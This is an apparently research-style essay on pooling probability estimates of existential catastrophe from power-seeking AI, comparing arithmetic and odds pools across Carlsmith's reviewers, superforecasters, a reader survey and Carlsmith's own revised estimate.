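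Ord answered that scientific experts often do endorse tiny probabilities. They build a model, calculate a result of one in a trillion, and report that as the probability without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He agreed that a tiny number from a calibrated and suitably humble forecaster would be strong evidence, but thought we are rarely in that situation.

Sevilla accepted part of the objection. He agreed that the average is right for estimates that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one forecast that assumes advanced AI will come from today's methods and another that assumes it will come from emulating human brains. The overall probability is then the average of the forecasts, weighted by the probability of each assumption. He still preferred the odds pool for all-considered views, meaning estimates from people who have already weighed the competing arguments,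 though he said the discussion had made him less confident.

He later suggested that what matters might be how much people's information differs. The odds pool suits forecasters who have each combined many independent sources in ways that are hard to separate. A commenter asked him how to pool estimates of extinction risk that spanned many orders of magnitude and came from fitting different curves to the same data. He recommended the average. The wide spread meant most of the uncertainty was about whether very large disasters are more common than some of the curves implied, and he thought the priority was to rule that out. He would also have reported the median.

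Ord also argued that no rule that uses only the numbers can always be right. Suppose A, B and C are each dealt one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since that person would have said 0%. The correct probability is therefore 100%, but every standard pooling method gives 50%. Sevilla replied that this case is unusual. Pooling works better when each additional forecast adds less information than the one before, and here the second adds more than the first.

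### Which description fits Carlsmith's reviewers?

Although Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers for overall probabilities, nearly all of their answers match the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. The estimates therefore look more like the output of one model with twelve sets of inputs than like all-things-considered views.

Thorstad's 0.00002% is much like the numbers Ord complained about. If he had allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was badly mistaken, and used Carlsmith's original 5% for that case, his overall estimate would have been about 0.05%, more than two thousand times higher. The odds pool would then have been 2.4% instead of 1.28%. He could have done this without giving up any of his objections to the argument.

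There is also little sign that any reviewer had private information. The reviewers had all read the same report, and they disagree mostly about how to interpret arguments that anyone can read. Neither Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking nor Soares's about warning shots depend on unpublished results. On Aumann's account, there is little reason to pool such differences as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

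This weakens the case for letting the exact size of Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's answers matter. It doesn't fully justify the average, because the reviewers' views are not twelve mutually exclusive theories of which exactly one is true. Nanda's 9%, for example, probably already includes some chance that people like Soares are right. The average also gives Soares a full twelfth of the weight, and the arguments for averaging don't show whether he deserves more or less. The average does describe fairly well the position of an outsider who has read the reviews and can't tell whose judgment to trust.

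### Each pooling rule has a matching penalty

A scoring rule is a formula for penalising a forecaster once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, which the computer scientist Eric Neyman wrote with Tim Roughgarden, matches every proper scoring rule with a way of pooling forecasts.

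Neyman illustrates the idea with two experts who give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. If you copy the forecast of an expert picked at random and are penalized by the Brier score, or squared error, your expected penalty is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't.

If you forecast the average of 30% instead, the penalty is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Both are 0.04 lower than the average penalty from copying a random expert, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. The odds pool of 25% gives penalties of 0.5625 and 0.0625, so it does worse than copying a random expert if the event happens.

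With the logarithmic penalty, the odds pool guarantees a larger improvement over copying a random expert than the average does, as it did for the pair of 0.1% and 50%. Here the odds pool improves on a random expert by 0.11 whichever outcome occurs, while the average guarantees an improvement of only 0.04.

To find the matching pool for other scoring rules, write $G(p)$ for the score that a forecaster with probability $p$ expects after reporting it honestly, where the score is minus the penalty. The pooled probability is the one at which the slope of $G$ equals the average of its slopes at the experts' probabilities. For the two penalties above,

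$$G_{\text{Brier}}(p) = -p(1-p), \qquad G'_{\text{Brier}}(p) = 2p-1$$

$$G_{\text{log}}(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad G'_{\text{log}}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first slope is linear in $p$, so averaging slopes is the same as averaging probabilities. The second slope is the log-odds, so averaging slopes gives the odds pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* observes that both scoring rules are widely used, but linear pooling is far more common in practice than logarithmic pooling. Given the link between scoring rules and pooling methods, it suggests that people have somewhat overlooked logarithmic pooling.

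The next table shows the penalties for Carlsmith's panel.

| Forecast | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer picked at random (expected penalty) | 0.758 | 0.094 | 4.61 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic pool, 16.8% | 0.693 | 0.028 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| Odds pool, 1.28% | 0.975 | 0.0002 | 4.36 | 0.01 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, the odds pool beats the expected score of a randomly chosen reviewer by 0.25, whether or not the catastrophe happens. But if it does happen, the odds pool's penalty is more than twice that of the average. Oddly, the penalty that punishes confident mistakes most severely leads to the pool that gives confident people the most influence. This happens because the guarantee compares the pool with a randomly chosen reviewer. If a catastrophe happened, Thorstad's penalty alone would be 15.4, which raises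 the random reviewer's expected penalty so much that even a very low forecast improves on it.

Neyman's result therefore shifts the disagreement to what the pooled number is for. Ord's main worry was that a forecast with a good Brier or logarithmic score may not be the right one for making decisions. When the stakes are proportional to the probability, as in his gamble, the average is the natural choice for an outsider who trusts the experts equally. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe is in roughly that position. A measure that halves the risk would remove 8.4 percentage points under the average and 0.6 under the odds pool.

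Sevilla disagreed that the choice of pool should depend on how the result will be used. In his view, an ideal reasoner would treat the experts' answers as evidence, arrive at one best probability, and use it for every decision. The spread of the answers would affect only how readily that probability should change in response to new information. This seems right as an ideal, but it requires a model of how the experts arrived at their answers, and the simple pools are substitutes for that model.

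### A test on resolved questions

The forum user Simon M compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters, and every forecaster had equal weight. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Odds pool | 0.130 | 0.409 |
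| Odds pool, with the pooled odds raised to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The odds pool beat the average on both measures, even the Brier score, which is the penalty that matches averaging. That was possible because Neyman's guarantee covers the worst case, not typical performance. But the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of weights. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the odds pool's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116 and the average's from 0.138 to 0.122. In a later comparison on 330 more recent questions, also weighted by recency, the gap was smaller, with the odds pool scoring 0.090 and the average 0.094.

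The geometric mean of probabilities ranked first because it pulls forecasts down, and Metaculus forecasters had tended to overestimate the probability of events. Sevilla showed that its advantage disappeared when he reversed every question, so that "yes" meant "no". When he later reran the test, the rule no longer beat the odds pool, and he stopped recommending it even as a correction for that bias.

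Extremizing means raising the pooled odds to a power, which pushes the pool towards 0% or 100% to correct for forecasters who are too cautious. It didn't help here, and on Carlsmith's panel a power of 2.5 would cut the pooled probability from 1.28% to about 0.002%.

This test is decent evidence for the odds pool on ordinary questions, but it can't show how to treat Thorstad's answer. Simon M's script places forecasts on a grid of 99 values from 1% to 99%, so the test includes no answers below 1%, while four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave one. The nearest equivalent for Carlsmith's panel is an odds pool with every answer below 1% raised to 1%, which gives 6.1%.

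Other evidence has similar limits. Sevilla cites the study of 69 geopolitical questions, in which the odds pool did better than both the average and the median. He also cites David Seaver's 1978 experiment, in which eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions and the two pools performed about equally well. The individual probabilities there were between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two pools rarely differ by much.

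### Does Carlsmith's model imply a risk of 1.6%?

In his 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the prize-winner that Ted Sanders criticised, Alex Bates (who posts as Froolow) applied the odds pool to a version of Carlsmith's argument. He surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates removed the timelines premise by asking respondents to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been invented, and he added a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

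Bates borrowed his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together, and he repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

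Low answers have a large effect on this calculation because a high answer on one step can't make up for a low answer on another. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and a sixth at 100% multiply to about 1.3%.

The average of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%, and Sanders argued that this should have been the headline figure. The contest's original sponsor had said that a figure as low as 3% would substantially change its plans, so the pooling method determined whether the essay's result seemed low enough to justify that change.

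Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. One imagined Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and about 94%. The average is 47% and the odds pool is 0.4%. The critic thought that such people disagree because they picture the world differently, so drawing each step separately misrepresents both of them. Bates replied that 0.4% still seemed like the better summary to him, because the average treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%.

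When another commenter asked about this, Bates recalculated his results with each respondent's six answers kept together.

| | Odds pool | Arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing the answers lowers the two figures by about a third and a little under half, respectively. The pooling rule makes a much larger difference, a factor of six or more in both rows. Sevilla thought the essay's real fault was assuming that the steps were independent, and that Bates should have applied the odds pool to each respondent's total, which gives the 2.3%.

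The most damaging criticism of the 1.6% uses Bates's own results. He described them as showing how likely we are to live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and 7.6% of them were above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least about 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Another critic made the same point with coins. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with no way to tell which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The odds pool of 1% and 49% is about 9%, and at that probability the same bet appears to lose about $11 on average.

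Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. He compared the problem to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year, but houses wired by one electrician have a 50% risk and the others have 1%. No house has a 10% risk. The owner of a safe house needs to do very little, while the owner of a dangerous one should replace the wiring or sell, so a buyer should first find out who did the wiring. He thought that funders should likewise spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

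That is sensible advice, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. Until the owner finds out who did the wiring, a fair price for fire insurance depends on the average risk. Bates could defend the odds pool by treating his 5,000 results as forecasts to combine, but then they wouldn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world. The results come from people's opinions, and a survey of single numbers can't distinguish someone who is sure that the risk is 50% from someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, because both would answer 50%.

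His result also depended heavily on a few low answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step and recalculated. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

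## What happened when superforecasters answered the same questions?

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered its questions, each working alone. Eighteen gave a single number as their overall estimate, with a median of 0.25%. The arithmetic pool is 2.6%. The odds pool is 0.17% if we leave out one answer of 0.0%, and zero if we take that answer literally. The superforecasters then discussed the questions as a team, and the median in May 2023 was 1%.

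The May 2023 medians are Good Judgment's. The pools, products and removals below are new calculations from the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts.

### Two rounds of forecasts

Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after the exchange collapsed.

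The superforecasters took nearly the same survey as the twelve reviewers. According to Carlsmith, the only addition was a question about the multiple-stage objection, which asked whether forecasters got a different figure by multiplying the premises' probabilities than by estimating the overall probability directly.

After the first round, Good Judgment posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added forecasts too. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

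The table compares the medians, using Soares's answers to all six premises and treating bounds as exact.

| Premise | Twelve reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 72.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 57% | 13.5% | 5% |
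| Catastrophe | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 2.75% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Product of the six medians | 13.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters and the reviewers mostly agree about the first three premises. In May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic about all three than Carlsmith had been in his report. They disagree with him and the reviewers about whether misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, and even more about whether such damage would grow into permanent disempowerment.

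The superforecasters also disagreed about the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the first round, seven of the 20 who gave a single number for it put it at 20% or lower, and nine put it at 95% or higher. This is partly a question about values, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much with those.

The overall median rose fourfold between the rounds, but it's hard to say why, because the superforecasters had argued with each other, new people had joined, and ChatGPT had come out.

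### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The six May medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall median. The two figures need not match, because the person with the median estimate for one premise may be far from the median on another. Suppose three people assign the following probabilities to two premises.

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
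| Person B | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Person C | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 27% |

The medians of the premises multiply to 9%, but the median of the products is 27%. The difference can also go the other way. If three people answered two premises with 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 90% and 90%, the medians would multiply to 81% and the median product would be 9%.

In the real forecasts, the product of the premise medians was lower than the overall median only in May 2023. It was 0.9% in the first round, more than three times the overall median, and for the twelve reviewers it is about five times the overall median.

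The other reason is that some superforecasters' overall estimates don't match the product of their probabilities for the premises. In the first round, 13 of the 18 numerical estimates roughly match, and two of the other five are very far off. The spreadsheet identifies the superforecasters only by number and by whether they were AI experts. AI Expert 4's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate is 5%. AI Expert 9's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate is 15%, the highest of the 18.

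In both cases the overall estimate equals the answer for disempowerment. These two people may have given their total probability of disempowerment instead of one conditional on the earlier premises. If so, their overall estimates are probably closer to their beliefs than the products are. Replacing the two estimates with the products would lower the arithmetic pool from 2.6% to 1.5% and the odds pool, excluding the 0.0% estimate, from 0.17% to 0.09%.

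The individual forecasts from May 2023 are not public, so nobody outside the project can work out how much each cause contributes to the gap between 0.2% and 1%.

### Answers that needed interpretation

Carlsmith made a few changes to the public spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. The original data listed 0.01% as AI Non-expert 8's answer to four questions. Carlsmith thought the written review called for different answers, so he changed the entries to "No answer" for alignment difficulty, "Less than .5%" for disempowerment, "<.5% or 5%" for catastrophe and "Well below .5%" for the overall estimate.

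The change matters mainly for the odds pool. Adding this person's estimate to the other eighteen as 0.01% would give an odds pool of 0.14% and a median of 0.2%. Adding it as 0.5% would give an odds pool of 0.18% and a median of 0.3%. Both odds pools leave out the 0.0% estimate. These differences are small, but they depend entirely on how someone converted a few sentences into a number.

AI Expert 10 gave two forecasts for each question, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. That seems reasonable, since one person should not count twice, but the average is itself an arithmetic pool. If the two overall estimates had been 0.19% and 0.01%, for example, their average would be 0.1% and their odds pool 0.04%. The spreadsheet has only the averages.

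AI Non-expert 10's overall estimate is listed as "20% or around 0%". At 20%, it would be the highest on the panel. The person's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%". They also gave 20% for the last premise, so that number may have been repeated by mistake. Adding this person at 20% would raise the arithmetic pool from 2.6% to 3.5% and put the odds pool at 0.22%. Adding them at 0.0002% would lower the arithmetic pool to 2.5% and put the odds pool at 0.12%.

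AI Non-expert 3 answered "Less than 1%". The calculations below leave out these three people and use the eighteen who gave one number.

### The same gap between the pools

| | Twelve reviewers | Eighteen superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest answers | 0.00002% and 77% | 0.0% and 15% |
| Arithmetic pool | 16.8% | 2.6% |
| Median | 2.75% | 0.25% |
| Odds pool | 1.28% | 0, or 0.17% without the 0.0% |
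| Arithmetic pool, a sixth of the answers trimmed from each end | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| Odds pool, trimmed the same way | 3.3% | 0.34% |

The reviewers' figures are six to eleven times the superforecasters' under each of the three rules, if we leave the 0.0% out of the odds pool. But the choice of rule matters more than the choice of panel. The superforecasters' arithmetic pool is about twice the reviewers' odds pool, so someone comparing those two figures would conclude that the superforecasters were more worried.

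The 0.0% came from AI Expert 2, who also gave disempowerment 0.0%. It may be a true zero, or the spreadsheet may have rounded down a small number. If the disempowerment answer was just under 0.05%, the six premises multiply to at most 0.0000015%, and the odds pool would be 0.09%. The odds pool is 0 if the analyst keeps the estimate as a true zero and 0.17% if the analyst discards it. The arithmetic pool is 2.6% with this person included, whether or not the zero is rounded, and 2.8% without them.

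Apart from the zero, AI Expert 8's 0.000002% moves the odds pool most, halving it from 0.34% to 0.17%. AI Expert 1's 0.000009% moves it nearly as much, and removing both would raise the pool to 0.69%. AI Expert 9's 15% moves the arithmetic pool most, but it adds only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for Soares. The five highest answers still make up 94% of the sum.

Thorstad's 0.00002% looks less unusual next to these forecasts, because three of the eighteen superforecasters gave lower probabilities. This is some evidence that very low answers are a normal result of asking people these questions and not peculiar to Thorstad. None of the superforecasters came close to Soares's or Kokotajlo's high estimates.

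It is weaker evidence that such low answers are right. Like Thorstad's, they are low because one or two premises were given tiny probabilities. AI Expert 8 thought it certain that alignment would be difficult, given the earlier premises, and then gave high-impact failures 0.001%. AI Expert 1 gave both disempowerment and catastrophe 0.1%. If AI Expert 1 had used Carlsmith's 95% for catastrophe, their total would be about a thousand times higher and the odds pool would be 0.25%. A record of accurate forecasts is also little evidence that someone can tell one chance in ten million from one in ten thousand, because testing that would take a vast number of resolved questions.

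AI Experts 4 and 8 were among the four superforecasters who declined to make their reviews public. Readers therefore can't study the reasons behind the answer that halves the superforecasters' odds pool, as they can with Thorstad's number.

### Do the experts among them agree?

The spreadsheet labels ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. All ten experts and eight of the non-experts gave a single overall number.

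| | AI experts | AI non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| Odds pool, without the 0.0% | 0.06% | 0.55% |

The experts' pooled probability is slightly higher than the non-experts' under the arithmetic pool, but only about one-ninth as high under the odds pool. The experts gave the three lowest answers and the highest one, while the non-experts' answers range only from 0.1% to 12%.

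This pattern may be weaker support than it first appears for Sevilla's case for the odds pool, which depends on extreme answers coming from informed people. The experts disagree with one another far more than the non-experts do, and we might expect their answers to be closer together if expertise had given them better evidence about the same question. Each group is also so small that two or three unusual forecasters could produce the whole pattern.

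### The 6% forecast for 2200

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI directly. In May 2023, their median probabilities were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct, or had its future potential drastically curtailed, because it lost control of AGI.

This 6% and the 1% are forecasts for different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the 1% includes the chance that advanced systems never arrive. The 6% also covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy Carlsmith's six premises.

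Multiplying 6% by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 removes the first difference and gives 2.4%, though this is again a product of medians. A forecaster could consistently believe in a 1% risk by 2070 and a 2.4% risk by 2200. The 2.4% still isn't comparable with the reviewers' pools, because the reviewers' question stopped at 2070.

The two sets of questions also define the technology differently. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith accepted that the definitions make this possible but wondered whether they justify so large a gap.

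### A complaint about another tournament

Superforecasters also gave low estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate Forecasting Research Institute project. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert at 3%. The two groups did not converge, even though the organisers paid participants to persuade one another.

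Carlsmith cited that tournament as further evidence that superforecasters give lower estimates than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant objected in a comment that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged in any depth. The participant said that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that people put much less effort into the estimates than readers of the published accounts would assume. Another participant found the early discussion moderately productive, but said that the organisers had spread it across too many questions (59) and that it had little further effect after a couple of weeks.

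Both complaints are about the tournament, which had its own participants and format, so they are not evidence about how carefully Good Judgment's panel discussed Carlsmith's six premises.

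## Is Carlsmith's own move from 5% to above 10% a better anchor?

Carlsmith's "above 10%" is a better guide to his own view than his original 5%, which he soon decided was too low. But it is a poor substitute for the reviewers' answers, because it is one person's lower bound and doesn't show how much the reviewers disagree.

How much Carlsmith's revision matters depends on how his estimate is used. If it is the anchor, or headline figure, the revision at least doubles the number readers see. If it is pooled as a thirteenth answer alongside the reviewers', moving it from 5% to 10% raises the arithmetic pool by 0.4 percentage points and the odds pool by less than 0.1 percentage points. The pooled figures in this section are again new calculations from the twelve overall estimates.

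### What changed between 2021 and 2022

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes that fit his six premises. Including other power-seeking catastrophes would have raised it to 6 or 7%. The "above 10%" in the note he added in May 2022 seems to include them, so the like-for-like rise could be as small as from 7% to just over 10%, well short of a doubling. But he later wrote that he had more than doubled his 5%, so the difference in scope probably accounts for little of the change.

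Carlsmith was already using the new figure in March 2022, in a talk to a student group at Harvard. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), he said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, which run from incentives to disempowerment. He did not yet have precise new probabilities, and he was concerned that splitting the argument into six premises had lowered his estimate.

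Fairly small increases in the probabilities of those four premises would double the overall probability. Carlsmith originally gave them 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%. If we raise them to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50% (figures invented for illustration) and leave the other two premises alone, the overall probability goes from 5.1% to 10.4%.

Shorter timelines alone could not have doubled Carlsmith's estimate. He gave APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070. If he had become certain of it and changed nothing else, his 5.1% would have risen only to 7.9%. Katja Grace, who discussed these questions with him, suggested a comparison with a boat trip. If you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill you, your risk of dying is 8%. Becoming certain that the waterfall is there raises your risk only to 10%.

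### The objection that 5% was too confident

Rob Bensinger, an early reader of Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and he thought adding a percentage point or two hardly helped. To him, the world already looked like one in which such a catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it. He asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the existing evidence did not. He argued that a long and careful study of a true claim shouldn't end with 94% confidence that it is false, and he suspected that the error came from multiplying the probabilities of so many premises.

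Bensinger also worried that people who write about AI risk prefer low numbers because high ones sound alarmist. He considered 5% as bold a prediction as 95%.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously and said 5% might be too low, though at times it seemed too high to him. But he thought Bensinger's test was too strict. Suppose Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. His next one might be right, and the world would then look just as it does now, but we should still give it a low probability. Another participant argued that 95% is a bolder estimate than 5% here, because most events described in this much detail never happen.

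The Bob example is a good answer to the general principle, since even a sound method will sometimes give a low probability to something true, but it doesn't show that 5% was the right number for AI. Carlsmith later tested that number and moved somewhat closer to Bensinger's view as a result.

### Carlsmith's explanation for the change

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith divided his 5% estimate by his 65% estimate for timelines to get the probability of catastrophe in a world where APS systems exist. The result is about 8%, so he had been roughly 92% confident that humanity would be fine even after building such systems. But when he imagined facing billions of machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

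He blamed the mistake on how abstract the danger feels from a distance. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If they could see such a model now, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and they put it at 10% if the model turns out to be less impressive. Their overall probability should be

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

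But the frightening model is still hypothetical, so they guess 20% for that case instead of 50% and arrive at 18% overall. When the model appears, they jump to 50%, although they had expected it to appear.

This inconsistency could cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and they agree now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so the deal looks good. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

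The essay also gives a limit on how far people should expect their probabilities to rise. Suppose your probability is $p$, and there is a chance $q$ that evidence will later raise it to at least $x$ times $p$. Your current probability should equal the average of your possible future ones, so

$$q \times xp \le p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{1}{x}$$

By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50% chance of doubling. He acknowledged that he might have since received enough worrying evidence to justify the change. If he had instead just been wrong, he thought it best to say so and move on.

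Carlsmith's revision is a good reason to stop using the 5%, but much weaker support for any particular replacement. At 10%, with timelines still at 65%, Carlsmith would be about 85% confident that humanity would be fine after building APS systems. A reader who finds the 92% implied by the 5% estimate absurd may not find 85% much better.

Anticipated fear can also mislead. Carlsmith mentioned people with a phobia of flying, who should not raise their estimate of a crash in advance just because they know it will seem more likely once they are on the plane. He called whether to trust an anticipated reaction a judgment call, and said that he tends to trust his future self, who will have much more information. That is reasonable for him, but it gives no reason to agree to a reader who doesn't expect to be frightened.

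### An anchor or a thirteenth answer?

The table compares using Carlsmith's figure alone with adding it to the reviewers' twelve. It treats "above 10%" as exactly 10%.

| Carlsmith's figure | Used alone | Arithmetic pool of thirteen | Odds pool of thirteen | Median of thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15.9% | 1.42% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 16.3% | 1.50% | 3.5% |
| Left out (twelve reviewers) | | 16.8% | 1.28% | 2.75% |

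Adding either of Carlsmith's estimates lowers the arithmetic pool and raises the odds pool, because both estimates lie between the two pools. Either one raises the median to Tarsney's 3.5%. Carlsmith's change of mind therefore makes almost no difference as an input.

Carlsmith's figure has some advantages as an anchor. No one else can move it by giving an extremely low probability, as Thorstad can with the odds pool. Carlsmith had also spent far longer on the argument than we could expect of a reviewer, and he knew what his own premises meant, so we don't have to guess whether he misread the last one, as Anonymous 2 may have.

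But Carlsmith's estimate is unstable. In a footnote to the original report, he wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. By the time of the Harvard talk, he could reach 40% or higher in some moods and still fall quite low in others. If we add him to the panel at 1%, the arithmetic pool is 15.6% and the odds pool is 1.25%. At 40%, they are 18.6% and 1.72%. His changes of mood therefore affect a pool of thirteen people much less than a headline figure based on him alone, which would vary by a factor of 40.

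"Above 10%" is also only a lower bound, so the estimate could be 11% or 30%. Readers who see it in a headline will probably remember it as 10%.

Carlsmith's revised estimate is also not independent of the reviewers. In the talk, he said that the amount of disagreement disturbed him, with some people at 70 or 80% and others very low. He was "hazily incorporating" it into his estimate, and he admitted that his method was not especially principled. The extreme answers therefore still influence the anchor, but by an amount no one can calculate. Kokotajlo may have influenced it more directly, since Carlsmith thanks him in *Predictable updating about AI risk* for pointing out some of the same patterns in reasoning years earlier. Adding Carlsmith to the panel probably counts part of Kokotajlo's view twice.

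The greatest weakness is that Carlsmith is judging his own argument. He acknowledged in the report that he and the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. In the discussion with Bensinger, one participant suggested that such biases run in both directions, because people who want to protect their credibility have a reason to give low estimates, while people who choose to work on AI safety do so partly because their estimates are high. Carlsmith tried to correct for his own selection but could do so only roughly.

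Eight of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below 10%, and the other four were above it. A headline figure of 10% is not far from the middle of the panel, and it happens to match the arithmetic pool with two answers winsorized at each end. But it doesn't show how far apart Thorstad's and Soares's estimates are.

### His response to the superforecasters

After the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1%, Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little but did not give a new number. He had read some of their reviews, and the arguments had not changed his view much. He was also unsure how much to defer to their forecasts about the distant future, where their record is less well tested. He said he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

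Carlsmith also thought that the last premise, on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, was largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer on it. This explains only a small part of the disagreement, because leaving out that premise raises the product of the superforecasters' median answers from about 0.2% to about 0.5%, still far below 10%.

Carlsmith accepted that he had to move at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was, and he thought he would have expected lower numbers. Suppose he had been at 11%, had thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did, and would have gone up to 15% if they had not. When they did come out lower, he should have dropped to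 10%, because

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 11\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small update can be consistent. Such an update would be much harder to defend if he had expected the superforecasters to agree with him.

An anchor lets a reader avoid choosing a pooling rule only if it isn't combined with another estimate. A reader who gives Carlsmith and the superforecasters equal weight, for example, has to choose one, because 10% and 1% pool to either 5.5% or 3.2% depending on the rule.

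### The age of the estimates

Carlsmith published his revision in May 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A year later, he wrote in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that the previous six months had made him more worried at a gut level, although he had already explicitly expected rapid progress. He suspected that he should have felt this worry earlier. The superforecasters' answers then pushed him slightly the other way.

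In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version of the report less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection that Thorstad co-edited. Another writer, summarizing the shorter version, gives Carlsmith's estimate as greater than 10% by 2070, the same as in 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. Anyone who quotes "above 10%" should give its date, because the estimate predates that move.

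The reviewers gave their estimates between 2021 and 2023, and some are now more out of date than others. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave an overall estimate of 2%, but Wallace put the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 10%, while Anonymous 1 put it at 90%. If progress since then has convinced a reader that these systems will certainly be feasible by 2070, the reader can divide each overall estimate by the corresponding timelines answer, which gives 20% for Wallace and 2.2% for Anonymous 1. Wallace's 2% therefore depends far more on his view of timelines than Anonymous 1's does. With Wallace at 20%, the arithmetic pool would be 18.3% and the odds pool 1.6%.

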